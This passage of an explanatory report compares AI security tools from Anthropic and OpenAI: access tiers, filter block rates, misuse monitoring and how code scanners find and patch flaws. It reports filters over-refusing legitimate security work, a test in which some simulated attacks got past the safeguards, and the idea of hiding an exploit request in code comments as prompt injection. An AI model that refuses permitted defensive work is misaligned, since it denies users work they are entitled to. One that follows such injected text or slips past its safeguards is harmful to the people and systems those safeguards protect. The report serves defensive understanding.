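| Task | Without approval | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code, including a search for flaws in the customer's own source code | Normally passes | Open to everyone on Fable 5.1 and later |
| Patching a known flaw | Normally passes | Benign |
| Triaging security alerts | Normally passes | Benign; open to everyone |
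| Validating a finding by exploiting it | Often blocked | May set off the filters; approved customers can do it under Defense Access |
| Analyzing malware | Uncertain | Benign in the July list, but may set off the filters according to the October rules |
| Authorized penetration testing | Blocked | High-risk dual use; needs Red Team Access |

In July Anthropic listed malware analysis as benign, but in October it warned unapproved customers that its classifiers might interrupt such work. A likely explanation is that a request to explain a piece of ransomware contains the ransomware, and the filters also check attached files. A small company that finds a suspicious attachment therefore cannot count on a public model to analyze it.

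Whether the customer has the source code also matters. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can scan source code with Opus 5 and 5.5, but requests to scan compiled programs may fall back to Opus 4.8. Most businesses buy their software in compiled form, so they can check a web form they wrote more easily than an accounting package they bought.

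OpenAI divides the tasks in a similar way. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026, directly compares the company's access levels. It describes the test in which vetted defenders received a working exploit for a published flaw in React and ordinary users did not. At the default level, one of the first two layers stopped the request. Either a filter flagged the chat and pointed the user to the vetting program, or the model declined and offered substitutes, such as a tool that checks which version is installed and rules for spotting attacks in logs.

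Even the model available to vetted defenders declined when OpenAI asked it to attack a live system. It offered instead to help check whether the customer's own systems were exposed. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber went further.

These examples show that a refusal affects some customers more than others, but not how often each outcome occurs, because OpenAI chose them to explain its access levels. For a published flaw in somebody else's software, the version check is usually enough, because the owner of an affected version should install the update whether or not an exploit works. A flaw in the customer's own code has no version number to look up, so the substitutes are much less useful there.

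### How often filters block honest work

There seems to be no independent measurement of what share of legitimate defensive requests a public model's filters block, though a firm would want to know this before relying on the model. The figures in circulation measure other things.

At the June launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that under 5 percent of sessions triggered the safeguards on average. Most of those sessions presumably had nothing to do with security, so the average is a poor guide to what a security team would experience. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives two outside results. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity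 questions. The Vals AI result is more relevant to security teams, but benchmark questions about security are not necessarily defensive work.

Security researchers complained about Fable 5's safeguards as soon as the model appeared. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told TechCrunch that a request to “write secure code” set off the safeguards. These complaints show that the filters blocked some harmless requests, but not how often, because people whose requests went through had little reason to post about it.

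Anthropic's billing rules offer indirect evidence that wrongful blocks are more common in security than in some other categories. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before answering, but only in the categories where it says wrongful blocks are rarest (biology, copying its models, and developing rival models). Security is not one of them. On the same help page, Anthropic told users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks.

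The block rate has also changed several times. The classifier that Anthropic added on 1 July flagged harmless coding and debugging more often than its predecessor. By September, Fable 5.1 produced fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 60 percent fewer security blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said protection was just as strong. If both statements hold, more than half of Fable 5.1's security blocks stopped requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer. Anthropic did not say how many blocks remain, so a customer who met constant refusals in the summer can learn more by trying again than from the percentages.

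### Why misuse monitoring needs stored data

Many business customers used to buy Claude with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic checked prompts and answers and then discarded them. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this for Fable and Mythos and began keeping all traffic to those models for 30 days.

The third layer of safeguards depends on that record. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so a check that discards each request immediately will miss it. Requests from a thief with a stolen company login may look ordinary individually and stand out only against the company's usual traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks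 to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says Anthropic also wanted to use the stored data to reduce wrongful blocks, so honest users may benefit too.

The argument supports keeping data for some time but does not establish how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic never claimed the period had to be 30 days.

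Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that strict rules govern who may see their data. Adding Anthropic as a company that stores it meant notifying customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic had acknowledged in a report that the retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without retaining prompts and answers (Willing 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

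Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on 1 September and released as a public beta on 23 November. The 30-day rule still applies, but the customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs in some deployments, scans the stored data at intervals. When the software detects a suspicious pattern, the customer receives a report that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's staff investigate. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though the cloud provider bills for storage. The system does not change which requests the model refuses.

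The system works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen login or an AI agent that breaks into systems its user never meant it to access, because the customer wants to know and can act. It works less well when the customer is the one misusing the model, because Anthropic has an alert but no conversation to read. Anthropic presumably accepts this because it offers the system to organizations it already knows, such as large banks.

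A customer also needs staff to read the reports, so the system is a poor fit for a company without a security team. Most such companies can't choose it anyway. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported in September that the June rule still applied to non-enterprise customers. A small firm that gives Fable its source code and asks for a list of flaws therefore leaves the code and the list with Anthropic for 30 days, possibly while the flaws are still unfixed. Firms that cannot accept this could use Opus 5, which Anthropic described in autumn 2026 as compatible with zero data retention.

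## How a product can pass on a restricted model's results

When a customer types a request, Claude Fable's filters have to predict how the customer will use the answer. A constrained product avoids most of this problem because the customer never types a request. The customer submits material, such as a folder of code, and the product runs a model on it in the background and returns a defined output. Similarly, a patient can send a blood sample to a medical laboratory and read the report, but can't tell the technicians what else to do with the equipment.

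### From a repository to an approved patch

Suppose the storage rental firm had a Claude Enterprise plan and kept its website's code on GitHub in a repository, which is a store of files and their past versions. An owner of the firm's Claude account would turn on Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security*, an administrator also has to install Anthropic's GitHub app and choose which repositories it may read. A programmer would then pick one of those repositories, or a single folder or branch in it, and start a scan.

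Claude Mythos reads the code, and the programmer has no chat window for instructing it. Minutes or hours later, the programmer receives a list of findings. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* (October 2026), each finding includes a description, the file and line number, the likely impact, steps to reproduce the problem, a recommended fix and a severity rating. One of Anthropic's examples, a web address that returns another customer's order, is almost identical to the storage firm's flaw. The firm would probably see a medium rating, which Anthropic gives to flaws that an attacker can exploit only after logging in.

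Mythos is used only to find flaws. To repair one, the programmer opens a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a model included in the firm's own plan works on the fix. A person must review and approve every patch. Anthropic wrote in August that a Mythos scan does not give the firm access to Mythos anywhere else.

This approval step guards against bad repairs more than against misuse. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* mentions research in which even near-frontier models, working without human guidance, struggled to fix a flaw completely or to avoid adding new bugs. At a firm where nobody can read the code, someone can still approve a repair, but that approval offers very little protection.

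### The models beneath Claude Security

Anthropic first tested the scanner in February 2026 as a limited research preview called Claude Code Security, and hundreds of organizations tried it. On 30 April, Anthropic opened the product to all Enterprise customers and ran the scans on Claude Opus 4.7, then its strongest public model (*Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). At that point the product did not pass on a restricted model's results, since Enterprise customers could have run Opus 4.7 on the same files themselves, though without the scanner's checks on each finding.

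That changed on 21 August, when Anthropic moved the scans to Claude Mythos 5, which most of these customers could not use directly. In mid-October the scans still ran on Mythos 5, although approved members of the Cyber Verification Program could already use Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security reported on 10 November that Enterprise customers could use the new Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the scanner among the products that run on it. Anthropic chooses which model the scanner uses, and customers cannot change it.

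Enterprise customers don't need approval under the Cyber Verification Program to use Claude Security, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026), published in October, and Anthropic's *Claude Security*, from late November. The October version rescans code as it changes and marks a finding as fixed once the repair appears. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that thousands of organizations have found more than a million vulnerabilities with the product since April, but nobody has independently checked that figure.

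In April Anthropic promised Team and Max customers access soon, but in late November the beta was still limited to Enterprise. Other Claude Code users can install a Claude Security plugin, which runs on the models already included in their accounts. The plugin therefore gives Team customers the scanner's method without the restricted model, unless they have separately obtained access to Mythos.

### Anthropic's case for defined outputs

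Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it toward harmful uses. It considers the risk much lower when users receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. In its example, the customer of a repair tool gets a list of patches that Mythos produced but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

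A scanner can avoid the difficulty of building filters strong enough for a general release, because its maker decides in advance what to ask the model. That leaves much less wording for the filters to check.

Filters on direct access let some attacks through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multistage attacks, five times each. For users without approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the safeguards set for Defense Access, the lowest tier of the verification program, they stopped 46 and the model completed the other four. That is a small share, but a blocked attacker can try again. A scanner, by contrast, gives users no prompt where they could ask for an attack.

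Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much the risk falls, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* presents the claim that it falls as the company's own reasoning. The claim holds only if customers cannot steer the model and its output either is of little use to an attacker or reaches only people entitled to it.

### How much a customer can steer

A Claude Security customer chooses the code, the folder and, in the version Anthropic documented in June, a regular or extended scan. Since 21 October, customers have also been able to add information in their own words. KIberblick describes a feature in which a team explains how it runs its software and which policies apply, and Claude turns this into a threat model, a document about what an attacker might want and how they might get it. The team can edit the document, which then guides later scans and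 severity ratings. The storage firm could use it to explain that door codes matter more than opening hours.

The feature is useful, but it feeds customers' text into the scanning process. The code does too, because it contains programmers' comments. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in material they are supposed to analyze, a weakness known as prompt injection, so a customer who wanted an exploit could try to hide a request for one in a comment.

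The fixed list of fields limits what a request planted in a repository could make the scanner produce, although several fields are free text. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended scope, but its August announcement gave no details. There seems to be no published test of how hard the scanner is to misdirect. An attempt would probably be harder than in a chat and easier to trace, since the request would sit in a repository connected to a paying company's account.

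### What a finding gives an attacker

Anthropic gave a patch and a security alert as examples of safe outputs, but Claude Security returns considerably more than either. Its findings include steps to reproduce the flaw and, since October, an explanation of how an attacker would reach it, with a diagram on request. For the storage firm's flaw, the steps to reproduce it are the whole attack, so a thief who obtained the finding could use it without a restricted model.

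When a flaw is in a browser or an operating system, the finding tells an attacker where to look, but turning it into a working exploit takes much more skill. Withholding the restricted model's exploit-writing ability from customers protects people in these cases. The protection will shrink as other developers' models learn to write exploits, because an attacker could then give the finding to one of them.

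Anthropic could make the findings vaguer, but programmers could then no longer reproduce a reported problem to check that it is real. The form of the output therefore offers little protection for logic flaws like the missing ownership check, and safety depends mainly on who receives the findings and whose code they describe.

### Who owns the code

Anthropic allows customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan. They may not scan code that third parties own or license to them, including open-source projects, unless it is part of the company's own codebase.

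The technical checks only control access to repositories. An administrator must install the GitHub app in the company's GitHub organization and grant it access to each repository, and Claude Security then checks that the user's GitHub account belongs to that organization. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic extended the product to GitLab and other hosts later in October. Such checks stop strangers from scanning private repositories they cannot open, but they do not show who wrote or owns the files, because anyone who has obtained a copy of another firm's code can put it in their own repository.

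Anthropic's published set-up steps don't require proof of ownership, so the rule depends mostly on the customer's promise. That promise has some backing because the customer must hold an Enterprise contract, which presumably leaves a company name and a payment trail. Anthropic also excludes Claude Security from zero data retention and may keep data to address usage policy violations. A criminal with stolen code would have to weigh the risk of leaving that record against the value of the findings. Anyone with a capable open-weight model could scan the same code without leaving a record, though perhaps less thoroughly.

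Most commercial software contains open-source libraries, and the exception for open-source code inside a company's codebase seems to allow the company to scan the copies it uses. A flaw found in one copy may also exist in thousands of other products, so a customer entitled to the finding could learn something that could be used to harm those products' users. Responsible customers will report the flaw to the library's maintainers, but the scanner has no way to ensure this.

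Open-source maintainers have a separate way to get the same kind of result. On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which uses the company's strongest models to run regular, free security scans of open-source projects that opt in (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*). The findings go to people who can repair the shared code.

### If someone steals a customer's account

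Anthropic's argument holds up well in the case of stolen accounts. A thief who takes over a Claude Security account can only scan the victim's repositories, while one who takes over an account with direct access to Mythos can point the model at any target, as far as the filters allow.

Losing an account that holds these findings may be worse for the victim than losing an ordinary account. The thief can read every open finding, with file, line and steps to reproduce, ranked by how easily an attacker could exploit it. If the victim sells software, its customers are exposed too. Anthropic warns that findings accumulate when a company schedules scans without making someone responsible for them. A longer backlog gives the thief more findings to use.

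Users can also export the list of findings as a spreadsheet or send it automatically to tools such as Slack and Jira, and Anthropic advises customers to keep the exported files as an audit trail. Since October, programs have also been able to fetch findings with an access token, which Pogorelec says has the same permissions as the user it belongs to. A thief might therefore need only a copied spreadsheet or token to get the findings.

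Anthropic lets administrators limit this somewhat by choosing which roles may run scans, and the check on each user's GitHub account may stop a thief who has stolen only a Claude password. But the login rules of the Cyber Verification Program cover only its members, and a Claude Security customer doesn't have to be one. The storage firm would be wise to adopt the rules anyway, and to fix findings quickly so that there is less to steal.

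### Selling results to other companies

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to security firms that want to use Mythos for their own customers. Approval under the Cyber Verification Program covers only a firm's internal work, and Anthropic treats unapproved use for customers as a violation that can cost the firm its place. As of 2 December 2026 it distinguished three kinds of customer-facing offer:

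| | Managed service | Constrained product | Unconstrained product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the model | The provider's staff | Software that the vendor built | Possibly the customer |
| What the customer gets | Finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed | Output for defensive security work | Whatever the product allows, such as answers to the customer's own prompts |
| Can the customer prompt the model or see its raw output? | No | No | Prompting is possible |
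| Status | Accepting applications | Accepting applications for Defense Access, with data retention | Not yet available |

The firm applies separately for each product or service it wants to sell. In each application, it describes how the product or service works, names a security contact, and gives the name and title of a company officer who takes responsibility.

The limit on constrained products affects firms that test security by attacking systems. A three-person testing firm with Red Team Access can apply to run a managed service in which its testers use Mythos against a client's website and deliver a reviewed report. It cannot yet offer a website where clients enter an address for Mythos to attack, because Anthropic accepts constrained products only for the defensive work of its lowest tier. The difference makes sense because a tester can check that the client owns the site and stop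 if something looks wrong, while an automated form would have to accept whatever address the client typed.

Anthropic has probably kept unconstrained products closed because they would let people bypass its vetting. If a vendor could put a Mythos chat window in its own product, the vendor's customers would get direct access without applying. Some platforms built on Claude let people use it directly, but a user who wants fewer refusals there has to apply to Anthropic in their own name.

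Anthropic was supplying security vendors before it published these categories. In April, CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz were building Opus 4.7 into their products. In August, Anthropic said it was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into products for teams that protect hospitals, utilities and banks, among others.

### OpenAI's partners

OpenAI's rule for approved Daybreak customers is stricter than Anthropic's. They may not resell their access, pass other people's requests through it, build it into a product, or let outside users benefit from it in any other way. Unlike at Anthropic, a security company with Daybreak Red approval cannot get permission for a particular service by filling in another part of the same application.

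The product's vendor has to join a separate partner program. According to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*, OpenAI started the program in June 2026 and let participants use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals in their own products and services, without giving their customers direct access. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI announced 16 large partners in August, including IBM, Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare and Sophos.

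By December the program was called the Daybreak Defense Network. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two arrangements that closely match those Anthropic accepts. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into a limited workflow and the customer sees selected results in a tool it already uses. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, cites the evidence for each verdict and has analysts review the recommended repair. Depending on the engagement, partners may also perform penetration tests, red teaming and incident response, according to an OpenAI release carried by Pipeline.

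Anthropic and OpenAI allow much the same things but admit sellers differently. Anthropic publishes what an applicant must prepare and how long a decision should take. A company interested in OpenAI's network can still only register its interest and wait for OpenAI to contact it. Sophos can manage this wait, but a small security firm cannot plan a service around it.

### The Daybreak plugin in Codex

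OpenAI also sells security tools directly. Its closest equivalent to Claude Security is the Daybreak plugin in Codex, which consists of Defense Factory, which scans code and prepares patches, and Red Team, which tests web applications.

Access to the plugin is separate from the Blue or Red approval that OpenAI requires for reduced refusals elsewhere. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reported in November that one part of the plugin, Defense Factory, was in preview and the other, Red Team, was in an early-access program. A company may therefore be able to use Defense Factory without passing Daybreak's vetting, but it can't count on getting access to either part. OpenAI ties its specialized cyber models to Red approval, so plugin users can't assume that the plugin runs on one of them.

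Each person who starts a cloud scan in Defense Factory needs a personal GitHub connection, a requirement similar to the check in Claude Security. But the customer has more influence over what follows, because engineers can examine the evidence in Codex, add context and refine the proposed patch before they test and merge it. The plugin therefore constrains users less than a scan that returns a finished list.

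Red Team can give customers evidence that an exploit would succeed, even when the ordinary model would refuse to provide a working one. Anthropic does not promise such evidence from Claude Security. Red Team's agents read the source code, look for ways in and confirm that a vulnerability is real. After the repair, they test whether the patch blocks the exploit. OpenAI confines the agents to isolated environments and uses a check called Guardian review to control which applications and addresses they can reach. These limits matter more here than in a code scanner, because software that attacks a running application can do damage if somebody gives it the wrong address.

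### What the end customer receives

In late 2026 the routes compared as follows:

| Route | What the end customer does | What the end customer receives | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security app | Chooses its own code | Mythos findings with location, steps to reproduce, severity and a recommended fix | Enterprise plans, public beta |
| Claude Security plugin | Runs scans in Claude Code | Findings and patches from models its account includes | All Claude Code users, beta |
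| Managed service using Claude | Hires a provider | Work that the provider's staff have reviewed | From providers that Anthropic approves |
| Constrained product using Claude | Uses a vendor's tool | A defined defensive output, such as a list of patches | From vendors that Anthropic approves |
| Daybreak Defense Factory | Chooses code, adds context, reviews patches | Investigated findings and proposed patches | Preview |
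| Daybreak Red Team | Sets the boundaries of a test | Confirmed vulnerabilities and a retest after the repair | Early access |
| OpenAI partner's product | Uses a vendor's tool | Selected results inside that tool | From partners that OpenAI accepts |
| OpenAI partner's service | Hires a partner | The outcome of a test, investigation or repair | From partners that OpenAI accepts |

Customers who buy through another company also depend on that company's standing with the developer. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees policy violations, and a hospital that relied on that member's managed service could lose part of the service through no fault of its own. Anthropic approves each service and product separately, and approval for a provider's internal work doesn't cover what it sells, so a buyer should ask whether the service or product on offer is approved.

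## How an AI code scanner works, from scan to patch

Whichever route a customer takes, somebody has to check the findings, and the flaws that a scan misses stay in the code. This section uses the storage rental firm's missing ownership check to follow a scan from start to finish. Claude Security and OpenAI's Daybreak plugin work in much the same way. Over the summer, OpenAI documented most of the steps for its Codex Security plugin. That plugin appears to be the Daybreak plugin's predecessor, since OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* links to Codex Security's code.

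### Connecting the code

A Claude Security customer creates a project and connects up to eight repositories. The customer can put each one in scope, so the scan reports its flaws, or add it as context, so Claude reads it but reports nothing about it. The storage firm might put its website in scope and add the code for its electronic gates as context. The scan could then connect a door code on the website with a physical lock.

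OpenAI runs Defense Factory's scans remotely. Scans through the plugin run in Codex, and the findings stay on the customer's own machine.

### The threat model

The scan begins with a threat model, which covers entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive actions and risky components, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin*. An entry point is any place where outsiders can send data, such as the firm's login form. A trust boundary separates what a visitor controls, such as the contract number in a web address, from what the server controls. Displaying a door code would be a sensitive action.

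Claude Security writes the first draft of the threat model from the code, which doesn't contain every relevant fact. If a customer keeps its staff pages on a private network, for example, some internet attacks that look possible in the code can't happen, and the customer has to correct the threat model.

### Following data through the files

The flaw in the storage firm's code comes from how three files work together, not from any single line. One file takes the contract number from the web address, another passes it to the database, and a third sends the record to the visitor. To find the flaw, the scanner has to trace the number from where it enters to where it can do harm, and establish that nothing on the way checks that the visitor owns the contract. An invoice page that does make this check would be a useful clue.

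The model works in a loop, opening a file, reading it and picking the next one. For *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested a reviewer at Airbnb that had three tools, for reading a file, listing a folder and searching file names, and could take up to 60 turns.

Commercial scanners divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, the manual for the Claude Security plugin, describes a team of agents that maps the code, searches for flaws and reviews the results. The manual recommends scanning a large codebase one area at a time. The scan report states which parts of the code the agents examined, and customers should read that section because the agents may never have opened a folder that has no findings.

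### Trying to disprove a finding

The scanner now has a list of suspected flaws. In Anthropic's plugin, separate verifier agents analyze each one before it can appear in the report. For the storage firm, a verifier might look for an ownership check elsewhere in the code, such as in a filter that runs before every page loads. If it found one, the suspected flaw would be a false alarm.

OpenAI also tries to reproduce likely flaws where practical. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says that the company's cloud scanner does this in an isolated environment. For this flaw, that could mean starting a copy of the website, logging in as one customer and requesting another's contract. If the contract comes back, the flaw is real. Some flaws are hard to reproduce, and OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* tells users to keep findings without such evidence separate from validated ones.

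Successfully reproducing a vulnerability is stronger evidence that it is real than a second agent's agreement. Agents built on the same model may misread the same code in the same way, but a flaw is hard to dispute when the server returns the wrong customer's record.

### Severity and confidence

Severity describes how bad a flaw would be, and confidence describes how likely it is to exist. Anthropic's October documentation defines four levels of severity:

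| Severity | What an attacker needs and gains |
|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone on the network can read and change data, with no login, no action by a victim and no special conditions |
| High | The impact is serious, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's action, or the damage is partial |
| Medium | The impact is limited, and the attacker needs one realistic condition, such as a login |
| Low | The impact is limited, and the attack also depends on special conditions outside the attacker's control |

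The storage firm would probably see a medium rating, which is reasonable only if the contracts hold ordinary contact details. A threat model that explains what the door codes open should raise the rating to high.

In April, each Claude Security finding came with a confidence level, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Security enters public beta with Opus 4.7 vulnerability scanning and patching*. The October documentation lists no such field. OpenAI's plugin can sort findings by confidence, according to the *Codex Security plugin changelog*.

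The model assigns its own confidence scores, so a score of 90 percent does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such findings are real. A firm can check the scores by recording how many high-confidence findings its programmers reject.

### From a fix to a closed finding

When a user of Anthropic's plugin asks for a patch, one agent drafts it in a scratch copy of the code. A second agent reads the change and runs the project's tests, if there are any. The plugin delivers the patch only if the second agent concludes that the patch fixes the flaw, adds no new vulnerability and leaves the program's behavior otherwise unchanged. If not, the user gets a note explaining why.

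Where feasible, OpenAI adds a regression test, a small program that fails before the patch and passes afterward. The storage firm's test would log in as one customer and request another's contract. It would receive the contract before the patch and a refusal afterward. The firm could run the test after every later change to catch any that accidentally removes the check.

Human approval of a patch matters most at firms without tests, because the automatic review then relies entirely on reading the code. Anthropic's plugin marks patches reviewed this way.

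Claude Security marks a finding as fixed once the repair appears and reopens it if the problem returns, perhaps because a programmer restores an old version of the contract page. A user can also dismiss a finding as a false positive, an accepted risk or a duplicate, which keeps it out of later scans. This saves time, but a hasty dismissal can permanently hide a real flaw, so a second person should review dismissals occasionally.

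### Scanners that match patterns

Older scanners, usually called static analysis tools, apply rules written by people. One rule might flag every database command that contains text typed by a visitor, because an attacker could type a command of their own. Some also trace data between files, but they look only for what their rules describe.

Rule-based scanners produce many false alarms because a rule often can't tell whether something else makes the code safe. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) gives the example of a login page that passes a visitor's text to a database library. The code looks dangerous, but the library keeps the text separate from the database command. The paper cites a report in which the company Ghost Security classified 91 percent of 2,166 findings as noise, and evaluations by the US standards agency NIST in which only 8 to 30 percent of warnings were relevant to security.

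The storage firm's flaw shows the opposite weakness. A rule can match a dangerous command, but this flaw is a missing ownership check. A team could write a rule that requires the check on every page, but it would first have to think of the problem.

Rules are better than AI models at catching known mistakes. In the Airbnb test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read three files that loaded data in a known unsafe way, which can let an attacker run their own code on the server. It reported nothing each time. A rule that flagged the unsafe call would have caught all three. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also found that none of their three models could match the versions of outside libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities, as dependency scanners do.

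Anthropic and OpenAI both advise customers to keep their older tools. OpenAI's scanner can also check the alerts those tools produce and report whether the evidence for each one supports action, suggests that the alert doesn't apply, or needs further review. This may be more useful than another scan for a firm with many unread alerts.

### Why two scans of the same code differ

A rule-based scanner normally gives the same results every time, but if the storage firm scans its website with Claude Security twice in one afternoon, the two lists of findings may differ. Language models choose their words partly at random, and in a scanner those words determine which file is opened next. One run may read the invoice page early, find its ownership check and look for the same check on the contract page, while another may focus on the payment form.

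Repeating a scan finds more flaws. If one scan has a 60 percent chance of finding a flaw and the scans are independent, two scans have an 84 percent chance and three have 94 percent. OpenAI's deep scan uses this principle. Tessl's *deep-security-scan*, a copy of OpenAI's instructions, describes running several complete scans and combining their validated findings.

Repeated scans help less than they would if their errors were independent, because scans tend to miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 flawed code changes. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than if their errors had been independent. Repeated runs of a single model probably overlap even more in what they miss, and every run adds false alarms.

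Anthropic says scanning a smaller part of the code makes results more consistent. Its plugin records which version of the code each report covers. Customers need that record to interpret a finding that disappears in a later scan, because a programmer may have fixed the flaw or the scan may have missed it.

### What false alarms and missed flaws cost

If a scan returns 100 findings and a programmer needs 30 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 50 hours, no matter how many are real. The table compares three cases. The first uses the share of real findings in the Ghost Security report.

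| | 9 percent real | Two thirds real | 90 percent real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 9 | 67 | 90 |
| False alarms | 91 | 33 | 10 |
| Hours spent | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hours wasted on false alarms | 45.5 | 16.5 | 5 |
| Time per real flaw | 5 hours 33 minutes | 45 minutes | 33 minutes |

The time per real flaw is 30 minutes divided by the share of findings that are real, so improvements matter most when that share is low. Raising it from 9 percent to two thirds saves almost five hours per real flaw, and raising it from there to 90 percent saves another 12 minutes. A buyer should therefore not pay much extra for the last few percentage points, especially if the scanner achieves them by reporting fewer findings.

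Suppose a strict filter cuts the list of 100 findings, two thirds of them real, to 50 findings, of which 45 are real. Now 90 percent of the findings are real, and checking them takes 25 hours instead of 50. If an hour of the programmer's time costs $100, the firm saves $2,500. But the filter has also discarded 22 real flaws. If each has a 1 percent chance of leading to a break-in that costs $50,000, the expected cost is $500 per flaw, or $11,000 in total. The filter saves money only if a missed flaw costs less than about $114 on average.

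These inputs are invented, and a firm would need to substitute its own. The calculation also assumes that the firm would have repaired the 22 flaws. If a firm has time for only ten repairs, a strict filter does little harm as long as the ten worst flaws pass it.

### Independent tests of missed flaws

Yang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, tested models on 265 code changes from nine large open-source projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a flaw that somebody later discovered. The models received the change, its description and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if it explained the flaw's cause.

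Grok 4.6 found the most flaws, 78.1 percent, and MiniMax M3 found the fewest, 32.5 percent. GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three quarters, too close to Grok's result to tell apart in this test. Reading only the first finding in each of Opus 5.5's reports would have saved a programmer time but caught between 47 and 55 percent of the flaws, compared with 74 percent for the full reports.

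In 68 percent of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave a different explanation. In one case, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left the program using memory it had already released. All eight models reported a problem in the affected file, but four described it as a memory leak, which is usually much less serious. A programmer who trusted that description could have fixed the wrong thing.

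Yang and colleagues also compared two security tools with the same models working alone. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin found 47.5 percent of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the model alone found 55.8 percent at about a fifth of the cost. The plugin did worse mainly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code, a sample scanner that developers can adapt, raised Opus 5.5's result by 7.7 percentage points on the changes it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. It was the only setup that found all ten flaws caused by badly timed parallel operations.

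The results for the two tools suggest that the software around a model can help or hurt. They don't transfer directly to Claude Security or Defense Factory, because Yang and colleagues ran Codex Security only on individual code changes, without executing any code. The flaws were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data, though the researchers found no clear sign that this affected the results.

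Airbnb's test avoids most of that problem because it used the company's own confirmed flaws, which outside researchers, hired testers and its own engineers had reported. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri showed the models either the code change that had introduced a flaw or the whole repository just before its repair. With the prompt that Airbnb uses for each task, the models found the following shares:

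| Model | 40 code changes | 49 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 percent | 61.2 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 percent | 71.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5 percent | 36.7 percent |

These samples are small, and each test ran only once. With 49 repositories, Sonnet's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 82 percent. Claude Security used Opus 4.7 in April, but here the model ran in Airbnb's reviewer, with instructions not to report doubtful findings in code changes. On 12 of the 40 changes, it opened no files and reported nothing. It did much better on whole repositories, where the instructions required a longer search, so its low score on code changes partly reflects how Airbnb used it.

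All three models had trouble with flaws that use up a server's resources, flaws in business rules, and data that passes through many services before it does harm. They also missed leaks of information that only the company knew to be sensitive. They could miss a leak of the storage firm's door codes for the same reason if its software stores them under a name like "field 7", so the codes are worth mentioning in the threat model.

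### Measuring false alarms

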